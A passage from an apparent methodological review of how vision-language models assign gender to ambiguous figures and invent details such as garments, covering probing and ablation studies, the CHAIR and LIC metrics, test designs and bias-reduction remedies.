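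Some of the male answers could also come from a preference for the first option, because the question always put "male" before "female". That wouldn't explain why nurses and hairdressers got such different results, but it could raise the male share for every job. A tester should ask half of the questions in the opposite order.

The percentages don't show how strongly a model favors one gender, either. A model that gives "male" a probability of 51% for every picture, and always writes the more likely word, will answer "male" 100% of the time. With an open model, a tester can record the two probabilities instead. The tester could also allow "cannot tell" as an answer, which is the correct answer if the pictures are as neutral as intended.

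All four models are small, and none is a current commercial chatbot. The results are a good reason to run this test on newer models, but they can't be used to predict how those models will answer.

### Whether the habit comes from language

A model might answer "male" because of something in the picture, or because it learned from text to treat an unspecified worker as a man. To separate these causes, a tester can name the job without showing a picture and ask the model to guess the worker's gender. If the model answers "female" when given only the word "hairdresser" but "male" when shown a photograph that doesn't reveal the hairdresser's gender, a habit learned from text doesn't fully explain the "male" answer.

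Marin-Llobet and colleagues say they asked the forced-choice question without an image, but they give no results for those answers. The question doesn't name a job, so without a picture it could only measure a model's general preference. They did measure gender associations inside Qwen2-VL while it processed the names of jobs. For "nurse", "florist" and "librarian", the female association grew stronger towards the end of the network, whereas with pictures it faded. This suggests that language isn't the source of the male answers, but the evidence comes from the model's internal associations rather than its answers.

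Other research on text alone has found similar results. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) asked ten language models to begin stories about people in 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only 5. The ranking of jobs from most female to most male still matched people's stereotypes more closely than it matched US employment figures. GPT-2 XL, which predates heavy training of chatbots on human feedback, made 82% of its characters men. The researchers suspect that this training caused the shift toward female characters, though the models differ in many other ways.

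The pattern also appears outside stories. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that women were modestly overrepresented among the fictional workers that four language models generated. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested pronoun use in 22 models. For jobs that women mostly do, models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash used "she" in more than 45% of cases and "he" in fewer than 4%.

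None of these experiments used the forced-choice question, and a model may treat an invented character differently from a figure in a picture. Still, a language model that almost never writes "he" for a female-dominated job doesn't simply call every worker a man. The content of the picture, or just the presence of one, probably contributes to the male answers.

A blank picture is a poor substitute for no picture. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) had six models write stories about a man and a woman with the original picture, with a blank one and with none, and measured which character had higher status. In the stories where GPT-4o gave one character more status, it favoured women by 13 percentage points with the original picture and by 8 with no picture, but favoured men by 1 point with a blank picture. All six models favoured men when the picture was blank. A tester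 who used only a blank picture could therefore mistake a model's reaction to an odd input for a bias in its language.

### Measuring gender inside the model

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also wanted to know whether the models associated the hidden figures with men internally. Inside the language model, the vectors that represent the picture, called visual tokens, pass through a series of steps called layers, each of which changes them. At any layer, the researchers could take the vector for one patch of the picture and see which words it most resembled.

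To do so they used an existing method, LatentLens, which projects an image vector into the same space as the model's vectors for text. They built a reference collection of words like "woman", "mother" and "actress", and an equal number like "man", "father" and "actor". For each patch they found the *k* nearest entries and calculated

score = (female entries − male entries) / k

where *k* was normally 20. If 14 of the 20 nearest entries are female and 6 are male, the score is (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. A score of 1 means that all of them are female, and −1 that all are male. The score for a whole picture is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest scores in either direction. In a picture with 1,000 patches, that would be 50 of them.

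To check the measure, the researchers tested it on a kitchen scene without people, where the score stayed near zero. When they added a man or a woman, the score moved in the expected direction at the place where the person stood. Over ten pictures without people, the average score was 0.001. Shuffling the male and female labels in the reference collection removed 98% of the signal, so the signal had depended on which words were labelled male or female. The score changed little when the researchers used 10 or 50 neighbours instead of 20.

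The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to tell women from men using the model's internal vectors for 200 pictures in which gender was visible. It was right 97% of the time at an early layer and 94.5% at layer 16, near the middle. On the ambiguous pictures, its estimates had a correlation of 0.52 with the word-based score. This is useful support because the probe doesn't rely on the word lists, but the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation.

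Near the middle of the network, the pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female on this measure, although the models mostly answered "male". The researchers call this "divergence". Pictures of nurses and makeup artists also leaned female internally, but for these the models mostly answered "female". Firefighters, construction workers and, unexpectedly, cleaners leaned male throughout. No job leaned male internally but got mostly "female" answers.

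The female associations were strongest in the middle or later layers and then weakened. For florists and the other jobs in the divergence group, they fell sharply near the last layer and in several cases became male. The male associations usually persisted or grew stronger. All four models followed this pattern, though the drop was mildest in LLaVA. A milder form of the pattern also appeared in the version of Qwen2-VL that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the researchers think the original training created the pattern and later training strengthened it.

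The groups make the jobs look more different than they are. Averaged over the four models, the share of male answers was 53% for preschool teachers, 43% for nurses and 91% for hairdressers. The divergence group includes preschool teachers and hairdressers but not nurses.

The researchers suggest that the late drop in the female association could explain why the models answer "male". A drop that begins several layers before the end could affect the answer, but one that appears only in the last layer's image vectors can't. The model writes its answer at a position after the picture and the question. At each layer, this position can draw on the image vectors produced by the layer before, so nothing uses the vectors that the last layer produces.

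Internal associations between jobs and gender might affect image search even if they never appear in a description, because some search systems compare vectors directly. In a preliminary test with photographs of florists and preschool teachers whose gender was not visible, the nearest pictures were of women 70 to 80% of the time. But the women in that collection were indoors in service settings and the men were outdoors doing physical work, so the search may have matched the setting rather than gender.

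### Clothing colour inside the model

The researchers used the same score to test the effect of a single colour. In pictures of construction workers and nurses whose gender was not visible, they changed only the colour of the hat or the scrubs. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat reduced a construction worker's male score by about half, though the score still leaned male. Pink scrubs more than doubled a nurse's female score compared with blue scrubs.

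This is better evidence about colour than a comparison of ordinary photographs, because the person, pose and setting stayed the same. It also shows that the pictures contained gender cues. Clothing colour can change the score by as much as a change of job does, but someone checking for faces and hairstyles might see no problem with blue scrubs. A tester should use the same clothing colours for every job, or vary them in the same way.

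The experiment measured only scores, so it doesn't show that pink scrubs would make a model answer "female" or write "she". The word "pink" often occurs near words for women and girls in ordinary writing, so a vector that represents only pink cloth could lie close to "girl" and "feminine". That is a simpler explanation for the scores than a change in the gender the model assigns to the person. Asking the model to describe each version and counting the gender words would show whether the colour changes what a user reads.

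### Which internal signals affect the answer

The layer measurements show only that certain associations are present when a model gives certain answers. The associations could be by-products that don't affect those answers. To test this, the researchers used ablation: they removed the associations and checked whether the answers changed.

They subtracted the average vector for male words from the average vector for female words and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction *d*. At layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, they then changed every image vector *h* to

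h − (h · d) d

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *d* and leaves the rest alone. They tested seven jobs with 20 pictures each. The share of female answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers, from 50% to 40% for librarians and from 45% to 30% for pilots. Firefighters stayed at 0%.

Removing the female association in the middle of the network changed the answers, so the association affects them and can't have been filtered out completely. The size of the effect is uncertain because the change for librarians comes from two pictures. Damage to the vectors might also push answers towards "male" if that is the model's default, and the researchers don't describe removing any other direction for comparison.

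They did include a random vector for comparison when they added a signal instead. They derived the direction from pictures of visible women and men, and added it to the image vectors for three jobs in the divergence group. At the middle layers, the share of female answers from Qwen2-VL rose from about 22% to 100% as they increased the signal's strength. LLaVA reached about 97% before its output began to break down. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. This shows that the models can use a female signal if it is strong enough, but not that the weaker natural signal works in the same way.

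Neither experiment shows where the female association fades or why the default is male. Adding the signal at late layers had no effect, but the vectors there are several times larger, so the same addition was relatively weaker. The researchers list both points as limitations.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, a different team from the one behind *Men Also Like Shopping*, compared the layers more systematically. They tested eight open models on photographs of people with labelled genders. They asked each model whether the photograph showed, say, a female nurse, once with the labelled gender and once with the opposite one. While the model processed the question with the wrong gender, they replaced the vectors at one layer with a mixture that was 40% from the other question. They then measured how much this changed the model's preference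 for "yes", and repeated the procedure layer by layer:

contribution of a layer = change from replacing its vectors / change from switching the gender in the question

In the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5, on one set of photographs, the contribution rose from 33% at the first layer of the language model to 65% at the last. In the other models, too, the language layers were generally the most sensitive. These results do not show that language causes the bias. The two questions differed only in a word of text, so the layers that process text would be expected to matter most. The gender was also labelled in these photographs, so a model that changes its answer when the question changes from "female nurse" to "male nurse" may simply be answering from the picture.

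The results for the vision encoder are harder to explain. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder processes the picture before the question is introduced, so its vectors should be the same for both questions, and replacing one set with the other should change nothing. But the reported contribution is about 34%, and it hardly varies among the encoder's layers. Until someone explains this, the encoder figures are poor evidence about where the answer comes from.

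Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the most sensitive layers were the best places to reduce bias. They weakened six layers of LLaVA-1.5, one at a time, and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's sensitivity and the change in their bias score. Six layers are too few to establish a correlation, but the layer with the second-highest sensitivity had almost no effect on the score. The researchers say their method shows where a replacement changes the output, not how bias arises. Of the two studies, the removal and addition experiments give better evidence about hidden figures, but they show only that the middle layers are involved.

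### Scenes with two people

When a picture shows a woman and a man, a model may recognise both genders correctly and still mix up who is doing what. It might write that a man is repairing a sink while a woman watches, when the woman is doing the repair. Two studies that predate current chatbots tested for this error.

Hall, Gonçalves Abrantes and colleagues (2023), in *VISOGENDER*, collected 690 real photographs covering 23 occupations. Some showed one person with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and others showed a worker with a client or patient. The models had to choose between phrases like "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". The captioning model BLIP-2 was right 92% of the time with one person and 93% with two people of the same perceived gender. With a woman and a man, it was right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another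 captioning model, GIT, was right 97% of the time with two people of the same perceived gender, but only 48% with a woman and a man.

Some of these errors favoured women. For the mixed pairs, the published figures for GIT imply that it chose the right pronoun for about 72% of the female workers and 25% of the male ones, because it chose "her" too often. BLIP-2 was slightly more accurate for men overall. It was also more accurate for men in jobs that mostly men do in the US, and for women in jobs that mostly women do. Each combination of occupation and genders had only five photographs, so the results for single occupations are imprecise.

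A year later, *GABInsight*, by Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, tested activities instead of jobs. The researchers generated about 5,500 pictures with DALL-E 3 and tested 12 models that match pictures with captions, including several versions of CLIP. For each picture, a model chose between two captions that differed in who was performing the activity. The researchers were looking for an error they call gender-activity binding bias, in which a model credits the activity to the person of the expected gender.

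When only one person was present, the models were right about 80% of the time, whether or not that person had the expected gender. With both a woman and a man in the scene, accuracy was 13.2% lower if the person of the unexpected gender was acting. The researchers also report a drop of 33.2% when a person of the expected gender is added to a scene in which someone of the other gender is acting. This drop is larger partly because the task becomes harder even without a stereotype. A model can caption a picture of one person correctly by recognising that person's gender, but with two people it has to work out who is acting. The 13.2% is a better estimate of the effect of stereotyping because both sets of pictures contain two people.

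The effect is also less general than it looks, because Abdollahi and colleagues chose activities that a language model strongly associated with one gender. The results don't apply to activities that people associate equally with both. The study tested only how well the models match pictures with captions, so it gives no error rate for a chatbot's descriptions.

More recent models still treat a woman and a man differently when they appear together. In a preliminary comparison, Xu and Wang found larger gender differences in how warmly models described characters in stories about a mixed pair than in stories about one person. But not every difference followed the familiar stereotype, since all six models in their main test made the woman the main character more often than the man.

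A tester could check a chatbot for this error by generating pairs of pictures in which a woman and a man swap places. For example, 100 pictures might show a woman repairing a bicycle while a man watches, and another 100 might show the reverse. If the chatbot credits the repair to the wrong person in 9 of the first set and 3 of the second, general confusion might account for about 3 errors in each set, and the other 6 errors in the first set would be the effect of gender.

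The tester should then repeat the test with an activity that people associate with women, such as ironing. If the chatbot more often credits the ironing to the woman by mistake, it is following the stereotype for each activity. If it credits the man by mistake in both cases, it generally tends to treat men as the ones doing things. A test that used only bicycle repairs could not distinguish these two patterns.

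## Checking descriptions for invented details

A chatbot can recognise everyone in a photograph and still say that one of them is wearing a necklace that isn't there. Researchers automated a simple check for errors like this in 2018, and many studies still use it.

### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced two measures under the name CHAIR:

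CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

A program searches the captions for 80 kinds of object that annotators had marked in the MS-COCO photographs. It uses a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person, and it doesn't count a hot dog as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or if one of the human captions mentions it. The researchers needed both sources because people leave many objects out of captions, and the annotators marked dining tables but not coffee tables.

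Here is a count for four made-up captions:

| Caption | Objects counted | Counted objects not in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| A woman with a handbag waits for a bus | person, handbag, bus | handbag |
| A man in a suit and tie works on a laptop | person, tie, laptop | none |
| A woman holds an umbrella and a phone | person, umbrella, phone | umbrella, phone |
| A man rides a bicycle | person, bicycle | none |

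The captions mention 11 objects, 3 of which are absent, so CHAIRi is 3/11, or 27%. Two of the four captions contain an invented object, so CHAIRs is 50%. If the man with the laptop is really wearing a cardigan, neither figure changes, because the 80 kinds of object include ties and handbags but no suits, dresses or skirts. As *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) notes, CHAIR needs a list of categories fixed in advance, so anyone testing clothes has to write a new list.

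Matching words also causes errors. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption saying that an empty park looks like a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. The program would count "people" as an invented detail. It also counts the colour orange as the fruit, and it misses an invented second person if the photograph already shows one person.

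In 2018, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the system. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, asked newer open models to describe 500 MS-COCO photographs and found invented objects in 30% of the descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL and 28% of those from InternVL2.5. These descriptions averaged 84 to 98 words, while the older captions were single sentences, so the higher rates don't mean that models have become worse. If each object mentioned has a 5% chance of being invented, a caption with three objects has a 14% chance of containing an invention, and one with ten objects has a 40% chance. Length is not the only cause, because another model in the same test averaged 64 words and invented objects in 39% of its descriptions.

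A tester who compares CHAIRs for women and men should therefore check whether the descriptions are equally long. If a chatbot writes more about women, it will have more opportunities to invent something about them.

Asking a model yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture can't replace checking its descriptions. A model that correctly denies that a woman is wearing a necklace may still give her one when it describes her. Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested Qwen2.5-VL both ways. Judging from its published scores, it wrongly answered "yes" only about 3% of the time, even for absent objects that often accompany the things in the picture, but it invented objects in 30% of its descriptions.

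### Why CHAIR can mislead when comparing women and men

CHAIRi is the share of the objects a model mentions that are invented, whereas the conditional measure, P(mentioned | absent), is the share of people without an object whose descriptions mention it anyway. The two measures can give very different results when women and men dress differently.

The earlier model mentioned 95% of real dresses and invented one for 3% of people without them. In the sample where 40 of 100 women and 2 of 100 men wore dresses, it would on average mention 38 real dresses and 1.8 invented ones for the women, so about 4.5% of the dresses it mentioned would be invented. For the men, it would mention 1.9 real dresses and 2.9 invented ones, so about 61% would be invented. A version of CHAIR for dresses would therefore suggest a huge bias against men, even though the model treats women and men identically.

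The totals can also hide a stereotype. If a model mentions a necklace for 5% of women not wearing one and a tie for 5% of men not wearing one, its overall invention rate could be the same for both genders. A tester has to compare the rates for women and men separately for each kind of object.

### Guessing gender from the wording

A different measure, LIC, doesn't use the photograph at all. It tests how much a caption reveals about a person's gender after the obvious words have gone. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, proposed it. They masked words like "woman" and "he", then trained a text classifier to guess the person's gender from the rest of the caption. They trained one classifier on a model's captions and another on human captions. In simplified form, the score is

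LIC = accuracy with the model's captions − accuracy with human captions

multiplied by 100. A positive score means that the model's captions reveal gender more than the human ones do.

True statements can raise the score as easily as false ones. Suppose the human captions for the 200 people above never mention clothes or give any other clue to gender, so the classifier is right half of the time. An accurate model mentions a dress for the 40 women and 2 men who are wearing one. A classifier that guesses "woman" when it finds "dress" and "man" otherwise will be right about 40 women and 98 men, or 69% of the sample. LIC is then 19, although every caption is true. The earlier model, which invented six dresses on women, mentions dresses for 44 women and 1 man and would score 21.5, nearly all of it because of real dresses.

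Wan and colleagues found that readers also infer gender from physical descriptions without gender words. Many of those descriptions could be accurate, so a high LIC score is a reason to check the words the classifier relied on against the photographs. The score can also depend on the sentence encoder, the program that turns captions into vectors. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites an earlier study in which LIC gave inconsistent results with different encoders.

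The classifier would be much more informative with matched photographs. If the women and men wear the same clothes in the same scenes, a classifier that predicts gender correctly well over half of the time on pairs it wasn't trained on must be using something the model wrote because of the person's appearance. If their hair differs, words about hair would have to be masked too.

### The pink dress and the longer captions

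The best-known example of an invented garment comes from captioning systems that predate today's chatbots. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, report that the 2022 research on LIC showed that models trained on MS-COCO wrote stereotyped captions, such as describing a "pink dress" on women who weren't wearing one. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* shows a similar error, in which a system described a man as wearing a suit and holding a banana, and the researchers marked "suit" as wrong. When a training caption mentioned a suit along with a gendered word, the word referred to a man 82% of the time.

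These examples show that such errors occurred, but not how often, or whether the systems made the opposite error as well.

In 2024, Hirota and colleagues examined captions that language models had lengthened. Developers use such captions to train newer models. The researchers compared human captions for the MS-COCO training photographs with three sets of lengthened captions. GPT-4 with vision wrote one set, ShareGPT4V, from the pictures. ChatGPT produced the other two by combining existing captions with the output of other vision software.

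| Captions | Average length in tokens | Share of objects mentioned | Captions with an invented object | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11.3 | 42.6% | 0% | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 44.6% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 59.4% | 9.2% | 14.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 61.7% | 20.7% | 17.4 |

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions carry a greater risk of gender bias and invented details. But the human captions could only have scored 0 on both measures, because LIC compares them with themselves and CHAIR assumes that anything a human caption mentions is in the photograph. If a person wrote "handbag" by mistake, CHAIR would count the handbag as real.

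The researchers also report an R² of 0.99 between LIC and the share of objects mentioned, so a straight line fits the points almost perfectly. But there are only four points, and they form two close pairs, one low on both measures and one high on both. Almost any two such pairs would produce a high R². The sets also differ in which models wrote them and how, so the amount of detail may not be the cause. Length alone fits less well, since ShareGPT4V captions are four times as long as FuseCap's but score only 3 points higher.

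The second half of the study has a fairer comparison. The researchers trained the same captioning model, BLIP, on each set of captions and tested it on other photographs. After training on human captions, it invented objects in 4.7% of its captions and had a LIC score of 5.5. After training on ShareGPT4V's longer captions, the figures were 21.5% and 14.3. Neither human-caption figure is zero by definition here, so the comparison is good evidence about invented objects. The LIC result is weaker evidence of stereotyping because longer captions have more room for accurate details about clothes.

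CHAIR could not have measured invented dresses in any of these captions, because dresses aren't among its 80 objects. It would also miss some invented people. In one of the published examples, the human caption describes a woman smiling over her dinner, and FuseCap adds a smiling man in black glasses standing nearby. CHAIR counts no error because the photograph does contain a person.

### The handbags

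The same study found an unexpected gender difference in how often captions mentioned real objects. When a handbag was in the photograph, ShareGPT4V captions mentioned it much more often for men than for women. Captions written by people showed almost no difference.

One possible reason is that handbags are less expected on men, so the model mentions them, just as people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". This would still be selective mention, even though it goes against the usual association between women and handbags. But models don't always mention unexpected items more often, because Wang and colleagues found that an earlier system mentioned dresses less often when the main person was a man.

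The difference may also come from the photographs themselves. Men's bags may have been larger or closer to the camera, or the bag may have belonged to a woman standing next to the man. A tester could check this by comparing bags of similar size that the labelled person is clearly carrying. The human captions may show no difference because captions of about 11 tokens seldom mention handbags.

The study's summary measure needs similar care. It averages the size of the gap between women and men across objects, ignoring which gender each gap favours, so random differences raise the average instead of cancelling out. If a model mentioned an object 60% of the time regardless of gender, comparing 20 photographs of women with 20 of men would still give an average gap of about 12 percentage points.

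### Invented details in newer models

*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives separate error rates for questions about whether an object exists and questions about its attributes, such as colour. GPT-5.2 made errors on 14.5% of the existence questions and 23.3% of the attribute questions, and the rates for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were similar. Answering these questions is a different task from describing a photograph, so the percentages aren't error rates for descriptions, but they suggest that a test that checks only whether objects exist would miss many errors.

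*Mitigating Hallucinations on Object Attributes using Multiview Images and Negative Instructions* (2025) uses face photographs with detailed descriptions written by people, along with questions to which the correct answer is "no". In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a person with glasses and black clothes. The same photographs would suit a test for gender stereotypes because the descriptions already record what each face shows.

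The most relevant results for unusual clothes come from *CDH-Bench* (2026), which compares ordinary pictures with ones that contradict common sense. GPT-5.4 answered 93% of yes-or-no questions correctly about the ordinary pictures but 64% about the unusual ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the unusual pictures (90% compared with 88%), but it did worse on them when the questions were multiple-choice (82% compared with 89%). A model that does worse on unusual pictures might describe a man's skirt as trousers, although the benchmark's categories are attributes, counting and relations, not gender.

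None of these tests seems to include separate rates for women and men. But they make it plausible that models add details that usually go with the rest of the scene. Rohrbach and colleagues noticed this in 2018, when one of their systems described a plate of broccoli "and a fork" though there was no fork. A program given only the picture predicted things like a bowl and carrots, while one given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first.

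*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found the same tendency in a small version of Qwen2.5-VL. The researchers used CHAIR to sort the object words in 5,000 descriptions into true and invented ones, then measured how much each word depended on the image. On average, the invented words depended on it significantly less, though some could still come from misreading the image, such as mistaking the edge of a collar for a necklace.

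### Leaving out the photograph

A tester can find out what a model would write from the text alone by sending the request without a photograph. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this at Stanford University with 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories. The questions were about subjects such as X-rays, paintings, licence plates and crowds, and were worded as though an image were attached. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

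The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the answers, counting an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro answered a question about a nonexistent crowd by saying that the image showed ninety-eight people.

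The rates depend heavily on the setting. Models' replies mentioned the missing image more often in the ordinary chat apps than through the programming interface. Adding a line that listed one attachment brought the mirages back. None of the experiments compared women and men, so the results concern invention in general.

On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy when they were given no images, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model used the picture. Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they just left the image out. A tester should therefore keep the prompt the same when removing the image, because a model told to guess may behave differently. Sending no image is also better than sending a blank one, which can change how a model treats women and men.

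A tester could send a model the prompt "Describe what the woman in this photograph is wearing" 200 times without an image, then do the same for "the man". The prompt needs to mention a gender because "Describe this photograph" would reveal little about gender without an image. Asadi and colleagues used 200 repetitions to see which diseases Gemini 3 Pro would find in nonexistent medical images, and it reported serious illnesses more often than normal results. A model might likewise describe women in evening gowns more often than women actually wear them.

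The tester would then send the same two requests with photographs of people who are not wearing necklaces. These made-up figures show how often a model mentions one:

| | "The woman" | "The man" |
|---|---|---|
| No photograph | 40% | 5% |
| Photograph of a bare neck | 6% | 1% |

Here the photographs prevent most of the invented necklaces, but the remaining ones follow the same pattern as the text. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model's associations with the word "woman" contribute to the errors. Nobody can see directly whether a given word came from the picture. For this reason, *Mirage Probes* (2026), which compares answers to each question with and without the image, treats the comparison only as a proxy.

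The tester can also keep the same photographs and change "the woman" to "the person" in the request. If the model then invents fewer necklaces, the word "woman" prompted some of them. If the rate stays at 6%, the model may be misreading the pictures, or it may be responding to the gender it infers from them.

### A procedure for checking garments

To measure invented details in ordinary descriptions, a tester should first list garments and accessories to check for. The list should include items people associate with men, such as ties and suits, items they associate with women, such as dresses and necklaces, and some neutral items, such as glasses. A tester who listed only women's clothes could hardly detect stereotypes about men.

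Two people then label every photograph without seeing the description or each other's answers. For each item, they mark "visible", "not there" or "cannot tell", and a third person settles disagreements. Covering the face and hair helps when the item can be judged without them, as do written rules for borderline cases such as long tunics. Another vision-language model is a poor choice of labeller, because it may invent the same garment.

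"Cannot tell" is for cases where the photograph doesn't show whether a described detail is there, such as a necklace on a neck that is hidden by a scarf or cropped out. It is best to report these cases separately, because people who accept guesses from base rates will judge them differently from a necklace described on a visibly bare neck.

Someone who can't see the photographs should then record which items each description mentions and who it says is wearing them. A simple word search would wrongly count "dress shirt" as a dress, "bathing suit" as a suit, and "she is not wearing a necklace" as a necklace. If a photograph shows several people, the record has to specify which person is described as wearing each item, or a necklace attributed to the wrong woman will be counted as correct.

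The last step is to compare the invention rates by perceived gender. Suppose a tester has photographs of 300 women and 300 men, and gets these results for necklaces:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not there | 180 | 270 |
| Not there, but the model mentions one | 9 | 3 |
| Cannot tell | 40 | 20 |
| Cannot tell, and the model mentions one | 10 | 1 |

Among people without a necklace, the model invents one for 5% of women and 1.1% of men. If gender made no difference, women would receive at least 9 of the 12 invented necklaces between 1% and 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence of a gender difference if the tester chose necklaces in advance, but much weaker evidence if the tester checked 20 items and reported only this one. In the unclear photographs, the model also guesses that there is a necklace more often for women (25%) than for men (5%).

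Small labelling errors can change the conclusion. Suppose both labellers overlooked a fine chain on 4 of the 180 women, and the model mentioned all four correctly. The true count would then be 5 invented necklaces among 176 women, or 2.8%, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would happen by chance about one time in six. Because more women than men wear thin necklaces, such oversights tend to make a model look more stereotyped than it is.

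For every photograph in which the model mentioned an item that the labellers had marked as absent, a reviewer should look again at full size to check whether the item is there. A reviewer who knows that all of these are suspected errors may be too quick to agree, so the tester can mix in photographs where the description and the labels matched.

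## Reducing stereotyped descriptions and judging the result

If a chatbot invents necklaces for women or calls them nurses, the ways a user can try to correct it depend on how much of the system they control. Any user can add an instruction to the prompt. A user who can send several images at once can also include a few images with sample captions for the model to imitate. Changing the model itself requires access to its parameters, which companies release only for open models.

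Researchers have tried all of these remedies, but mostly measured the results with multiple-choice questions or by counting gender words. Neither measure covers invented garments or details mentioned selectively, so a chatbot may still describe women as wearing necklaces that aren't in the photograph, even after a remedy that scores well.

### Gaps in 22 open models

Girrbach, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, compared the largest number of remedies. They first measured gender bias in 22 open models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. Hirota and colleagues took the yes-gap from this study.

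The researchers used 5,000 images of adults, half of them women, and tried to remove every image in which a job was recognisable. They asked 22 models about 20 personality traits, 21 work skills and 40 occupations, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". No photograph shows whether someone is greedy or works well under pressure, so "unsure" was the best answer to every question. But 12 of the models chose it less than 15% of the time. InternVL2-26B chose it most often, at 57%.

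For each question, the researchers compared the average probability of "yes" for men and for women, and counted a difference as bias if it was significant at p < 0.001. The models linked "moody", "arrogant", "stubborn" and "irritable" more with men, and "friendly" and "creative" more with women. They also linked a few positive traits, such as "humble" and "wise", more with men. They linked most skills, including planning and multitasking, more with women, and only "lead" and "work under pressure" consistently more with men. Their occupational associations mostly matched the US workforce, with carpenters and construction workers linked more with men, and nurses and secretaries more with women. InternVL2, among the most capable series in the study, had some of the strongest occupational bias, with three of its five models showing a significant difference for more than 80% of occupations.

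These percentages show how many differences were significant, not how large they were. If the researchers tested all 5,000 images together, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation would have been enough to be significant. The photographs also weren't matched, so if the women in them smiled more than the men, some of the result for "friendly" could be a response to smiles.

### Instructions in the prompt

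An instruction changes the text from which the model predicts each word, but not the model itself. Girrbach and colleagues added three instructions from Howard and colleagues to the questions for five of the models. One was a reminder that "people should not be judged based on their race, gender, age" or other physical characteristics.

The share of model and trait combinations with a significant gender difference fell from 86% to 80% (from 43 to 40 of 50). The share fell from 48% to 40% for skills and from 56% to 41% for occupations. Scores also fell by about 11% on two of the four general tests the researchers used. They consider the loss in general performance small, but 11% is a lot to lose for a reminder that had so little effect on traits.

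A tester could give a more specific instruction for descriptions, such as "Describe only what is visible, and put 'possibly' before anything you infer", which resembles the Norwegian museum's rule about observable elements. Unlike a general reminder about fairness, this gives the model something to write in place of "nurse". Girrbach and colleagues did not test an instruction of this kind, and well-meant instructions can backfire. When Asadi and colleagues told models to rely on visual evidence, most of them became more likely to describe images that did not exist. A tester would need to run the same photographs with and without the instruction to find out whether it helps.

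Makers of commercial chatbots also give them instructions that users usually don't see. These may already include rules about describing people, and the rules may differ between the chat app and the programming interface. A tester should record which one they used, the date, and any rules the maker had published by then.

### Example captions

A museum that wants alt text in its own style might paste a few of its pictures and captions into the prompt before the new picture. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's parameters stay the same, but the examples become part of the text it continues, so several captions about men in a row can make "man" a more likely next word.

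Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, measured this effect in six open models, including MiniCPM-o 2.6, Phi-3.5-vision and Qwen3-VL. They gave each model up to eight examples, which showed only men, only women, equal numbers of both, or a random selection. They repeated each of these conditions five times with different examples. Their measure of bias was the error gap:

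error gap = error rate for men − error rate for women

A negative gap means more errors about women.

In one task, the models saw VISOGENDER photographs of a worker with an object, such as a stethoscope, and had to continue a phrase with "his" or "her". With no examples, MiniCPM chose the wrong pronoun for 27.5% of the women and none of the men, a gap of −27.5 points. After eight examples showing only women, it chose the wrong pronoun for 27.2% of the men and none of the women, a gap of +27.2 points. The total error rate hid this reversal because it barely changed, from 13.8% to 13.6%.

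The size of that reversal is uncertain, because the gap had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across runs, but the direction was more consistent. On the harder version of the task, with two people in the picture, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 86% of the women after eight examples showing only men, and for 10% after eight showing only women.

Examples can also help. Eight examples showing only men reduced MiniCPM's errors about women in the stethoscope task from 27.5% to 8.7%, perhaps because examples of any kind make it clearer what the phrase should look like. Eight balanced examples worked even better, with a total error rate of 2.3% and a gap of −1.7 points. But balanced examples don't always close the gap. When the picture showed two people, Qwen-VL was given eight balanced examples and still made errors for 53% of the women and 2% of the men.

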